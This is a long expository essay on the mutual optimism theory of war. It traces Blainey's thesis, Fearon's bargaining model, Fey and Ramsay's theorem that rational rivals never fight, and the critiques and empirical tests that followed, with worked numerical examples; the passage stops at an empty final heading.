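# The mutual optimism theory of war

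## Blainey's explanation of war and the arithmetic behind it

The mutual optimism theory explains why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. According to the theory, wars start when rivals disagree about their relative power, so that each expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede in negotiation. "Mutual optimism" means that the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent. If one government puts its chance of victory at 70 per cent and its enemy puts its own at 60 per cent, the total is 130 per cent, so at least one of them has misjudged.

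The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the theory its best-known form in *The Causes of War* (1973). He began the research in the late 1960s, when he was professor of economic history at the University of Melbourne and his students were arguing about Vietnam. Paul Monk recounts in *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace* (Rationale, 2025) that a student leader urged Blainey to lecture on the causes of war, and he agreed on condition that the class could discuss any war except Vietnam. Political scientists have since restated his idea as a bargaining problem. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that the idea is incoherent as an explanation of war between rational rivals.

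### War as a dispute about measurement

Blainey describes war as "a dispute about the measurement of power." He compares diplomats to merchants who trade in boundaries, spheres of influence and commercial concessions. Each state has a price at which it will sell a concession and a price at which it will buy one. Unlike copper, power has no market price that both sides can look up, so each side bargains from its own estimate of its strength. When the estimates clash, the seller may ask for more than the buyer will pay.

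Blainey also likens a diplomatic crisis to a currency crisis. A country that imports too much can see the deficit in its monthly statistics, but a state that concedes less than its rival could take by force has no such figures. It can go on conceding too little for years, so long as its rival does not insist on war. Blainey finds this pattern in what he calls the death-watch wars of the eighteenth century. When a new ruler came to the throne or civil unrest broke out, rival courts concluded that the kingdom was weaker, while the kingdom went on bargaining as if nothing had changed. Each side then demanded far more than the other would yield, and each believed that it would win.

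Saying that diplomacy broke down does not explain a war. Blainey calls it "a description masquerading as an explanation", because the same contradictory estimates of strength wreck the talks and make fighting attractive. Battles then supply the evidence that diplomacy lacked. Once the enemies agree on who is stronger, they can agree on peace terms. Blainey credits the sociologist Georg Simmel with the point that exact knowledge of comparative strength would be the best way to prevent a war, but often only the war can provide it.

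Blainey uses the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as an example. France and Prussia were neighbours with quarrels to settle, and each went to war relatively confident of beating the other. Blainey remarks that Prussia and Afghanistan probably had equally contradictory ideas of their strength in the nineteenth century, but this did not matter because they had so little to do with one another. Napoleon III was captured and later went into exile in England, and the war left no doubt that Prussia was stronger than France.

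### Does imbalance keep the peace?

Blainey argues that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace, reversing the traditional view that an even balance does. Inconclusive wars in the eighteenth century led to short periods of peace. The War of the Austrian Succession began within five years of the War of the Polish Succession and ended in 1748 with a treaty that mostly restored the status quo. The Seven Years War followed eight years later. When Britain and France signed the Peace of Amiens in 1802, France was dominant on the continent and Britain at sea, so it was unclear which was stronger. They were at war again in little more than a year. The Napoleonic Wars produced undisputed victors, and a long peace followed.

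The First World War fits this rule poorly. Blainey lists it among the four most decisive general wars of three centuries, yet the next one came only two decades later. Two sympathetic readers, Patrick Sharon in *The Merchants of Mesopotamia and the Causes of the Persian Gulf War* (1996) and Geoffrey Lehmann in *The Paradoxes of War*, defend the rule by classing the war as indecisive. That risks judging how decisive a war was by how long the peace lasted. Blainey's own answer is better. Germany was weak through the 1920s and everyone knew it. Then it rearmed, and its leaders' estimate of German strength came to contradict the estimates in London and Paris. Blainey says that such agreement rarely survives a generation. But on this reading, agreement about relative strength keeps the peace, and imbalance matters mainly because a lopsided contest is easier to agree about.

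What do leaders look at when they judge their chances? A Hoover Institution review of an earlier edition gives Blainey's seven factors:

- military strength, and the ability to apply it in the likely theatre of war
- predictions of how outside nations will behave
- perceptions of unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country
- memories of what earlier wars were like
- prosperity, and the ability to sustain the kind of war the leaders have in mind
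- nationalism and ideology
- the personality and mental qualities of the leaders themselves

Only the first and the fifth lend themselves much to counting, which leaves plenty of room for two capitals to reach different answers.

The fourth edition, published in 2025, is the first since 1988. It adds an eighth factor, intelligence and counterintelligence, according to *Blainey's "The causes of war"* (Ned K., 2026). Blainey wrote a new preface, extended the survey to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and added or revised several of the 20 chapters, but kept his thesis. Lehmann illustrates it with Vladimir Putin, who expected his 2022 invasion of Ukraine to be over in weeks. The publisher's description, on the bookseller Harry Hartog's page for *The Causes of War*, also mentions a milder pattern, in which one nation expected to win and its rival expected at least to avoid defeat.

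Blainey argues by collecting cases and counter-cases, a method that Kirkus Reviews (1973) predicted would be criticized. A more serious problem is that he does not show why a disagreement about strength should ever rule out a deal. Showing this requires some arithmetic.

### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide at any point. A war would cost each of them 0.1, and the winner would take the whole territory. Both agree that A would win with probability 0.6. A then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and will refuse any smaller share. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will let A have anything up to 0.7. Every division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides.

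That set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, equals the total cost of the war, because that is what the two sides save by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon proved that such a range always exists if the sides agree on the odds, can divide the prize finely, and do not enjoy gambling. Costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares more about the territory has a lower cost. The puzzle is that war may well be worth fighting for A and still be worse for A than a deal that B would have accepted.

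Changing the odds moves the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, but doesn't change its width. If both sides agree that A's chance of winning has risen to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.8 and 1, which is as wide as before. Lake and Wan, in a 2025 essay for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war. Taken strictly, this counts against Blainey's claim that a preponderance of power favors peace, but not against his claim that agreement about relative power does.

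Now let the two disagree. A puts its own chance at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. A needs at least 0.6 and B needs at least 0.5, which makes 1.1, and there is only 1 to share. No deal exists. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for each side's estimate of its own chance, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the costs. The bargaining range vanishes when

$$p_A + p_B > 1 + c_A + c_B.$$

The costs stay at 0.1 each in these four cases:

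| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum | A needs | B needs | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 | none |

The second row shows mutual optimism, since the estimates add up to more than 1, but a deal is still possible because the excess is smaller than the cost of fighting. Mutual optimism also doesn't require both sides to be wrong. In the third row, if A's true chance is 0.7, A's estimate is exactly right and only B's is wrong.

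The last row is easy to overlook. B thinks it will probably lose, and there is still no deal, because A's confidence leaves B less than even a likely loser would accept. As Fey and Ramsay point out, the theory does not require both sides to think themselves more likely to win than lose. (One of them must, since two estimates of a half or less cannot add up to more than 1.)

Donald Wittman (1979) formalized the argument in *How a War Ends*. He modeled both sides as rational, with fighting continuing unless both believe that a settlement would make them better off. He noted that the two sides' estimates of their chances of victory need not add up to 1, because they rest on different sources of information. He also found that a reduction in hostilities can prolong a war. One possible reason is that less destructive fighting lowers the right-hand side of the inequality, so a smaller disagreement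 is enough to block a deal.

In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev uses "mutual optimism" more narrowly, for beliefs so optimistic that no deal exists. In his version, the two sides disagree about A's chance of winning because they disagree about how likely A is to be strong. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning if it is strong and a 0.4 chance if it is weak, and neither side knows which it is. A is 90 per cent sure that it is strong, but B thinks this only 20 per cent likely. Their estimates of A's chance of winning then differ by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which exceeds the total cost of 0.2, so there is no deal. An untested weapon that might prove decisive widens the gap between A's chances when strong and when weak, so even a modest difference of opinion can rule out a deal. If war is costly enough, however, no amount of optimism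 will cause it.

Fighting can close the gap again. If B, in the third row, loses some battles and cuts its estimate from 0.6 to 0.45, while A's estimate and the costs of fighting on stay the same, B needs only 0.35. Any share for A between 0.6 and 0.65 will then end the war. Slantchev cautions that the process is slow and noisy, since the stronger side can lose particular battles by bad luck.

### Why rivals do not simply share what they know

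Fearon reduced the many explanations of war between rational states to essentially two. One is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later, even if both agree on who is stronger. Suppose everyone knows that A has a 0.4 chance of winning today and will have a 0.8 chance next year. A can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. A can hand over at most all of this year's prize now, so if B expects to lose more than that in later years, B does better to fight at once. B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Neither side is optimistic or mistaken, so mutual optimism cannot be a complete theory of war.

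Fearon's other explanation is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Resolve is a side's willingness to bear the costs of fighting. Blainey blamed clashing estimates mostly on unreason, such as nationalism, yes-men and moods "which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon allows for that, and also for honest analysts who disagree because war is too complicated to forecast. But two fully rational leaders with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if rational leaders disagree, they must know different things. Two states may also agree on the odds and still fight because one has misjudged the other's resolve. Blainey thought war very unlikely between states that agree on their relative power, but Fearon seems right on this point.

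Each side gains by bluffing, so the two cannot simply pool their information and find the bargaining range. If B always told the truth and A believed it, a weak B could get better terms by claiming to be strong. Honest talk is therefore not an equilibrium (a set of strategies, one for each side, from which neither gains by departing alone). A knows this and discounts whatever B says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk, but largely because it brings a real risk of war, which a bluffer would be reluctant to run.

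Sometimes a strong side prefers to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Its government repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar thought Japan would not dare to attack and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan could not just announce how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

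This is about as good a case as the theory has, but it also exposes a weakness that Fearon noticed. The Tsar's advisers knew that Japan kept military secrets. A rational leader in that position should doubt his own estimate because he does not know what the other side knows.

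## Fey and Ramsay's proof, and whether real leaders meet its conditions

Fey and Ramsay turned that doubt into a proof. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, explains that if a country attacks only when it has good news about the balance of power, its eagerness to fight is bad news for its enemy, which should then become less keen to fight. Fey and Ramsay argue that between rational rivals these second thoughts are enough to prevent war. They introduce the argument with a game of dice.

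### Betting on the higher die

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own. They then announce at the same time whether they will play. If both agree, the higher number wins. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie is worth nothing. Each also pays a fee of less than 1/6, which represents the cost of war. If either declines, which represents a settlement, neither gains or loses anything.

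Suppose Alice thinks only about her own die. A 4 beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the fee. She therefore plays only on 4, 5 or 6. If Bob reasons the same way, they play in 9 of the 36 possible combinations.

But Alice's answer matters only if Bob agrees too, so she should choose as if he had. If Bob plays only on a 4, 5 or 6, Alice can only tie or lose with a 4, so she should decline with it. Bob reasons the same way, so both play only on a 5 or 6. Now a 5 can't win either, which leaves only 6. But if both play only on a 6, every game is a tie for which both pay the fee, so they never play.

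The table gives Alice's expected gain before the fee:

| Bob plays on | Alice has a 4 | Alice has a 5 | Alice has a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | +1/6 | +1/2 | +5/6 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | −2/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| 5 or 6 | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| 6 only | −1 | −1 | 0 |

(The fee already makes a 5 a losing bet in the second row, so the game unravels slightly faster than in Fey and Ramsay's telling. It ends in the same place.)

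If both players roll a 6, each would estimate a five-in-six chance of winning, judging by their own die alone. Their estimates add up to about 1.67, well above 1, so they are mutually optimistic. Rational players can therefore be optimistic based on their private information, but they can't remain so after taking into account the other's willingness to play. Fey and Ramsay then replace the dice with confidential reports on the quality of each country's troops or the reliability of its allies, and the same reasoning applies.

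### The theorem and its proof

The general version replaces the 36 combinations of dice with a list of "states of the world". Each is a complete description of one possible situation, including troops, tactics, allies and costs. Each country knows something about which situation it is in, but usually not everything. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The two sides have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.
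- Each side uses its information rationally. It never rules out the true situation, and it draws every conclusion that its information allows.
- War is common knowledge when it occurs. Both sides know that they are about to fight, both know that both know, and so on without end.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either can have a settlement instead.
- The terms of that settlement may depend on the situation, but not on how the sides behave. Nobody gets better terms by making threats or by waiting for the other side to ask for talks, and nobody gains from a surprise attack.
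- War costs both sides something that a settlement would save.

Under these assumptions, no equilibrium includes a war. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that there is an equilibrium in which countries A and B sometimes fight. Collect all the situations in which they do, and call the collection W.
2. In every one of these situations, A could have had the settlement and chose to stand firm. So, given what A knows, its chance of winning minus its costs must be at least as large as the share it expects from settling. The same goes for B.
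3. Because war is common knowledge, A never mistakes a situation inside W for one outside it. A's information sorts W into separate groups of situations that A cannot tell apart. A expects to do at least as well from war as from settlement in each group, so it must also do at least as well on average over the whole of W. B may sort W into different groups, but its average covers the same W.
4. Write $p$ for each side's chance of winning, $r$ for its share of the settlement and $c$ for its costs. Let $E$ be the average over W, weighted by the common prior. Then

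$$E[p_A] \ge E[r_A] + E[c_A] \quad\text{and}\quad E[p_B] \ge E[r_B] + E[c_B].$$

5. Add the two together. The chances of winning sum to 1 in every situation, and so do the settlement shares. This leaves

$$1 \ge 1 + E[c_A] + E[c_B],$$

which is impossible, because war costs something.

The same is true in the dice game. In the nine combinations where both players have a 4 or more, Alice wins three, loses three and ties three, and so does Bob. On average each loses the fee, so at least one of them must be wrong to play on at least one of those numbers.

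The fifth step relies on the common prior, because adding the two averages would prove nothing if A and B weighted the situations differently. The third step relies on common knowledge of war, which ensures that both sides average over the same situations.

Fey and Ramsay also use a slightly unusual definition of mutual optimism, in which each country puts its chance of winning above the share it expects from a settlement. If both agree on what the settlement would be, their estimates of victory must add up to more than 1, as in the usual definition. But the two countries could also disagree about the settlement. If each gives itself an even chance in war and expects only 0.4 from talks, both are optimistic by this definition although their estimates of victory sum to exactly 1. The theorem covers this case too, as well as any bargaining procedure the two sides might use once they choose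 to talk. Wittman's argument, with a fixed division on offer, is a special case.

Fey and Ramsay also put the argument in more everyday terms. If two countries both know they are about to fight, and they have a hotline, at least one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

### Why the assumptions are so strict

Two of the assumptions seem unrealistic, because states do gain by threats and a state that wants peace cannot always have it. Fey and Ramsay accept this, but adopt the assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war. They build a setting in which war cannot occur without mutual optimism.

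They show why with a game in which neither side is uncertain about anything. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each less than half the prize. If both negotiate, they split the prize evenly. If one negotiates while the other stands firm, the firm side takes the whole prize. Standing firm is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, so both stand firm and fight, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the model let the settlement depend on how the sides behave, it would include wars like this one, which optimism does not cause.

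Fey and Ramsay take a similar view of the assumption that war requires both sides, which in effect lets either one impose peace. In a companion paper they examined games in which a single country can start a war. War can occur in equilibrium in these games, but any equilibrium with war must include some situations in which only one side thinks war better than a settlement. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism explains little in such games, since war happens without it. That conclusion seems too quick, because a cause of some wars need not be present in all of them. This objection does not affect the theorem itself, but the theorem applies only to crises in which neither side can be forced to fight.

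### Agreeing to disagree

Economists have proved similar results. Robert Aumann showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, among others, later proved "no-trade" theorems, which show that it cannot be common knowledge between two people that both will gain from trading a risky asset. If someone with inside information is eager to sell shares, for example, the buyer has reason to suspect that they are worth less than the asking price.

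Fey and Ramsay's proof requires leaders to know less than Aumann's theorem does. They must know that they are both about to fight, but they don't have to know each other's estimates. The proof also goes beyond the no-trade theorems, in which a trader who refuses keeps what he already has, to cover cases where a country that refuses to fight gets a settlement whose value may be uncertain.

The comparison with trade supports the argument, but it also suggests that real leaders may not meet the proof's conditions. Stock markets are busy despite the same logic. Some people sell because they need the cash, but presumably much trading happens because buyer and seller both think they know better. If professional investors with money at stake don't follow the logic to its conclusion, cabinets may not either.

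### Which mistakes bring war back

The paper's second theorem addresses part of that worry. Fey and Ramsay keep the other assumptions but let leaders neglect some of their information, and they prove that war still does not occur. For example, a leader may be too busy to notice that an expected report never arrived, or may prefer not to think about an unwelcome one.

This is surprising, because a leader who ignores bad news is plainly biased. Suppose that A has a 0.8 chance of winning if its army is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and that the two are equally likely. A's leader believes good reports and ignores bad ones. When the army is bad, he still thinks the two are equally likely, so he puts his chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.4.

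But a leader who ignores bad news never rules out the truth, though his information is less precise. If he fights whatever the report, he must find war worthwhile at a 0.6 chance of winning, which is the right average over good and bad armies. If he fights only after a good report, he must find it worthwhile at 0.8, which is right in that case. B's average chance over the same situations is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The two sides' chances sum to 1 either way, so once again they cannot both gain from fighting.

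Worse mistakes do make war possible again. The simplest is delusion, in which a leader rules out the situation he is actually in. The leader of a country that is sure to lose may be certain that it will win, and he cannot infer the truth from his enemy's behaviour because he has already ruled it out.

The other mistake is subtler. A story can illustrate Fey and Ramsay's abstract example. Suppose that A will lose if its ally deserts or its supplies fail, which never happen together, and will win otherwise. The chance of desertion is 2/7, of supply failure 2/7, and of neither 3/7. When the ally is going to desert, A's leader considers that possibility and the one in which all goes well, but forgets that supplies could fail. When supplies are going to fail, he forgets that the ally could desert. In both cases he considers only one of the two ways to lose, so he puts his chance of winning at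 3/5. When neither will happen, he knows that he will win. B knows only the basic odds, and correctly puts its own chance of winning at 4/7.

The estimates of 3/5 and 4/7 add up to about 1.17. If each side would lose 0.05 by going to war, neither will accept an even split, and they fight. A's leader never rules out the truth and considers a real danger every time, but he never adds the dangers up. This failing seems no more unusual than ignoring bad news, so the second theorem is less reassuring than it might appear.

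Fey and Ramsay also prove that mistakes in handling information are formally equivalent to lacking a common prior. For any game between leaders who share a prior but mishandle information, there is a matching game between fully rational leaders with different priors in which the same choices are best, and vice versa. So the theorem has the same gap whether leaders mishandle information or simply see the world differently. Fey and Ramsay prefer to talk about mistakes because assuming different priors doesn't explain why they differ.

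### How well officials judge what they know

Leaders can look confident on the eve of war. Debs notes that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, a step certain to set off a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. But celebration is poor evidence that leaders think their odds are good. Fey and Ramsay point to the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted a preventive war while Germany "could still emerge fairly well from the struggle". A leader who thinks his chances are getting worse may welcome war now even if he doesn't rate them highly, which would make 1914 a case of a commitment problem.

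Larger bodies of evidence don't require researchers to infer beliefs from moods. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending courses at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and similar institutions in Canada and Norway. Each assigned probabilities to 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

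Statements that the officials rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Friedman scored each official by the average squared gap between estimate and truth, so lower scores were better. The average official scored 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to everything. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier were more often true, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit to their scores.

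This is evidence of bias, because the questions were about public matters that nobody needed secret intelligence to answer. But overconfidence is not the same as optimism. An official who is too sure of everything will also be too sure of defeat when the signs are bad, and two governments led by such officials might settle quickly.

Another of Friedman's experiments comes closer to Blainey's theory. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent, and the sum exceeded 100 for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Two governments that each ask whether they will win are in much the same position as the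 two groups of officials. Friedman himself draws the connection to mutual optimism.

Estimates that add up to 110 per cent do not by themselves break the theorem. The leader who throws away bad reports puts his chance of winning at 0.8 with a good army and 0.6 with a bad one, an average of 0.7. If B has no inside information and puts its own chance at 0.4, that average and B's estimate also add up to 110 per cent, but the second theorem still rules out war between them. Even without the theorem, an excess this small over 100 per cent may leave room for a deal.

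A less prominent but more damaging result is that when officials gave a statement a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Someone who is certain of a falsehood has ruled out the truth, and this is the delusion that makes war possible again. Some of these officials may have meant only that they were fairly sure, since they were answering a survey and their answers had no consequences. Still, this is the best evidence here that real people fail the theorem's weakest test of rationality.

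It is harder to say whether governments fail to meet this condition. Friedman measured quick intuitions, and very few of his questions resembled an estimate of victory. Organisations may do better than their members. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American intelligence judgements on nuclear proliferation and found that they were overconfident at first but improved. The officials in Friedman's study did better after spending about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence, scoring 0.274 against 0.291 for those who had not (lower scores are better). But his forecasting questions produced even more overconfidence than his factual ones, and leaders in a crisis often have no time for careful analysis.

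### Secret allies and the start of disputes

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub looked instead for optimism that a perfectly rational state could have. They used secret alliances, because a state with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than it looks to its opponent. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they took pairs of states and calculated each side's chance of victory from a standard index of national capabilities. Each side's estimate included all its own allies, public and secret, but only those of the opponent's allies that it could know about or guess at. They then compared the sum of the two estimates with records of when militarised disputes began, allowing for relative power, distance, type of government and existing alliances.

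With other factors held constant, mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 per cent, an increase of more than half. In another comparison, moving the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 raised it from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. The true effect could be larger, since the data leave out any alliance that is still secret. It could also be smaller, because states that expect trouble have more reason to look for secret allies.

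Bas and Schub calculated what each state ought to have believed, not what any leader did believe, so their study concerns private information and has no bearing on bias. Their result does not contradict Fey and Ramsay, who allow rational states to begin a crisis with clashing estimates. The theorem applies when both sides know that they are about to fight, and a militarised dispute can stop well short of that. The dispute may be how the two sides learn the information they lacked. In Bas and Schub's example, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, Serbia counted on Russian support and did not know of Germany's commitment to Austria-Hungary. The clashing expectations made the crisis worse, but Serbia and Austria-Hungary did not go to war over it.

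## How rational rivals might still fight

Fey and Ramsay's theorem rules out war partly by assuming that either side can have a settlement whenever it wants one. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2011) argues that this assumption would prevent war by itself, whatever the two sides believed. Its example has no uncertainty. A and B each have an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1/4, so each expects 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 from fighting. The settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5. B would rather fight, but under the theorem's rules A can choose to negotiate, and then B has to take the 1/5.

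In a real crisis, B could attack unless A raised the offer to at least 1/4. In their *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* (2010), Slantchev and Tarar point out that if a state could impose peace by declining to fight, the United States could have beaten the Iraqi insurgents that way. Saddam Hussein tried not fighting the invasion, but it did not help him.

The appendix also drops the assumption that nobody gets better terms by standing firm. Suppose that A gains an extra 0.01 whenever it stands firm and B backs down. If B fights, A gets 1/4 from war instead of 4/5 from the settlement, a loss of 0.55. Standing firm is then worthwhile for A if it puts the chance of a fight below 0.01/0.56, or about 1.8 per cent. Even a tiny bonus breaks the theorem, as Slantchev and Tarar stress, but it also allows very little war. With a bonus of 0.1, A would accept a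 risk of up to 15 per cent.

They conclude that the theorem does not depend on beliefs at all, which goes too far. In the games they use to show this, B already knows everything. When both sides have private information, the proof also needs the common prior, which is an assumption about beliefs. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that they meant these settings only as a thought experiment. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves open what happens when a state has to make concessions to avoid war.

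### A gamble over the terms

Slantchev and Tarar's own explanation is the risk-return trade-off. A tougher demand gains a side more if its rival accepts, but it makes war more likely. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B knows whether it is strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.25 chance. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong B will therefore accept 0.65 or more, and a weak B 0.15 or more.

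A can play safe by offering 0.65. B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 0.35. Or A can offer 0.15. A weak B accepts this, leaving A with 0.85, but a strong B fights, and A then expects only 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. If A thinks strength and weakness equally likely, the tough offer is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.5,$$

which is better than 0.35, so A risks war. A prefers the safe offer only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that B is strong. Write $p_s$ and $p_w$ for B's chances of winning when strong and when weak. The threshold is

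$$k = \frac{p_s - p_w}{p_s - p_w + c_A + c_B}.$$

A saves $p_s - p_w$ by not conceding as much to a weak B as it would to a strong one. It loses the combined costs of war, $c_A + c_B$, by fighting a strong B that would have accepted a larger offer. If war cost each side 0.25, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

In the arithmetic behind Blainey's theory, war happens because no deal exists, but here A can always get peace by offering B 0.65 and keeping 0.35. Suppose A is 65 per cent sure that B is strong. A then estimates its chance of winning at 0.425 and expects 0.325 from a certain war, which is worse than keeping 0.35. But the tough offer is worth 0.395 to A, because a weak B might accept it, so A makes that offer and risks war.

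Fey and Ramsay had objected that A is no longer optimistic by the time war begins. They are right if B can only be strong or weak, because a refusal then proves that B is strong, and A would now offer more. Slantchev and Tarar answer by adding a moderately strong B with an even chance of winning. Suppose A puts the chance of a very strong B at 20 per cent and of a moderately strong one at 33 per cent. A first offers 0.15. If B refuses, A knows that B is not weak, but still thinks it only 37.5 per cent likely that B is very strong. Given another chance, A would offer 0.4, and a very strong B would refuse that too.

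A would eventually learn the truth from enough refusals. Slantchev and Tarar modelled the hotline that Fey and Ramsay imagined by letting A reopen talks whenever B chose to fight. In this model, war never happened, but A never conceded anything, because even an unacceptable proposal would stop the attack. A also learned nothing from B's refusals, because they no longer carried a risk of war.

### Why a crisis is not a trade

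Slantchev and Tarar think the comparison with the no-trade theorems is misleading. They imagine that both a trade and a war begin with a handshake. A trader with bad news gains nothing by offering a hand, since the other trader might shake it, so an offer is a sign of good news. But a state in a crisis may offer its hand in the hope that its rival will concede. A weak state has as much reason to try this as a strong one, so the offer is little evidence of strength.

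Suppose that in the dice game, a player who declines must pay a small sum to an opponent who was willing to play. Alice might now agree to play with a 2, hoping that Bob will decline and pay her. Her willingness is then no longer good evidence of a high roll, so the reasoning that unravelled the original game is much weaker.

A strong state can still make itself believed through costly signalling, such as mobilising its troops at the risk of war. Optimism can therefore lead to war in a second way. Each side thinks the other is overconfident, takes risks to correct it, and may end up committed to fighting. Slantchev and Tarar contrast strong traders, who cannot conceal their strength, with strong states, which cannot reveal theirs. This contrast is too simple, since Japan in 1904 had good reason to conceal its strength. But they are surely right that willingness to fight is weaker evidence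 than willingness to trade.

### When more optimism means less war

In the take-it-or-leave-it model, Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when it is strong. They call A optimistic when it puts the chance that B is strong below the 71 per cent threshold. War then happens if and only if both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, reply that this is true by definition, because the threshold is the point at which A starts making offers that risk war. They also object that B, which knows the true odds, cannot really be optimistic.

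The usual definition, which counts rivals as mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, is more informative. When B is strong, it puts its chance of winning at 0.75, and A puts its own above 0.25 if it has any doubt that B is strong, so the estimates add up to more than 1. When B is weak, they add up to less than 1 unless A is certain that B is weak. Every war in this model therefore involves mutual optimism. But mutual optimism does not always lead to war, because if A is 80 per cent sure that B is strong, it will make the safe offer.

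Fey and Ramsay's other objection is more surprising. Once A is optimistic enough to make the tough offer, further optimism makes war less likely:

| A's belief that B is strong | A offers B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.65 | none |
| 70% | 0.15 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 10% |

Only a strong B refuses the tough offer, so the chance of war equals the chance that B is strong. But the table assumes that A's belief is accurate. If B is really strong half the time, they fight half the time when A puts the chance at 10 per cent, and never when A puts it at 80 per cent. Blainey mostly had in mind leaders who misjudge their chances, and the objection is much weaker in their case.

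Fey and Ramsay go on to test four definitions of mutual optimism:

- **A is confident enough to make the tough offer, and B is strong.** This is Slantchev and Tarar's definition. If A has even slight private information of its own, a weak B must sometimes fight too. The chance of this shrinks to nothing as A's private information does, so it spoils the "only if" without doing much damage to the mechanism.
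- **Both sides are strong.** Suppose that a strong side beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, other wars are even, war costs each side 0.05, and each thinks the other equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong B then refuses every offer, even from a weak A.
- **The two estimates of victory add up to more than 1.** In the same example a strong side puts its chance at 0.7 and a weak side at 0.3. A strong B and a weak A therefore fight although their estimates add up to exactly 1.
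- **No division exists that both sides would prefer to war, given what each knows.** In an example where strength varies continuously, this is true of only 2 per cent of possible pairings. In the equilibrium that Fey and Ramsay calculate, war breaks out in about three-quarters of them.

They find no definition under which mutual optimism is both necessary and sufficient for war once both sides have private information. If A, the side making the offer, is strong, it makes a high demand to show its strength, and a slightly weaker A copies it. Even an A that is almost certain to lose a war can do this, because it gains by seeming slightly less weak than it might have been. Stronger sides are more likely to fight, but they need only be strong compared with what their rival feared or hoped, so neither has to expect victory. These results depend on A having only one chance to make an offer, which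 gives it an unusually strong incentive to gamble.

### Optimists at peace and pessimists at war

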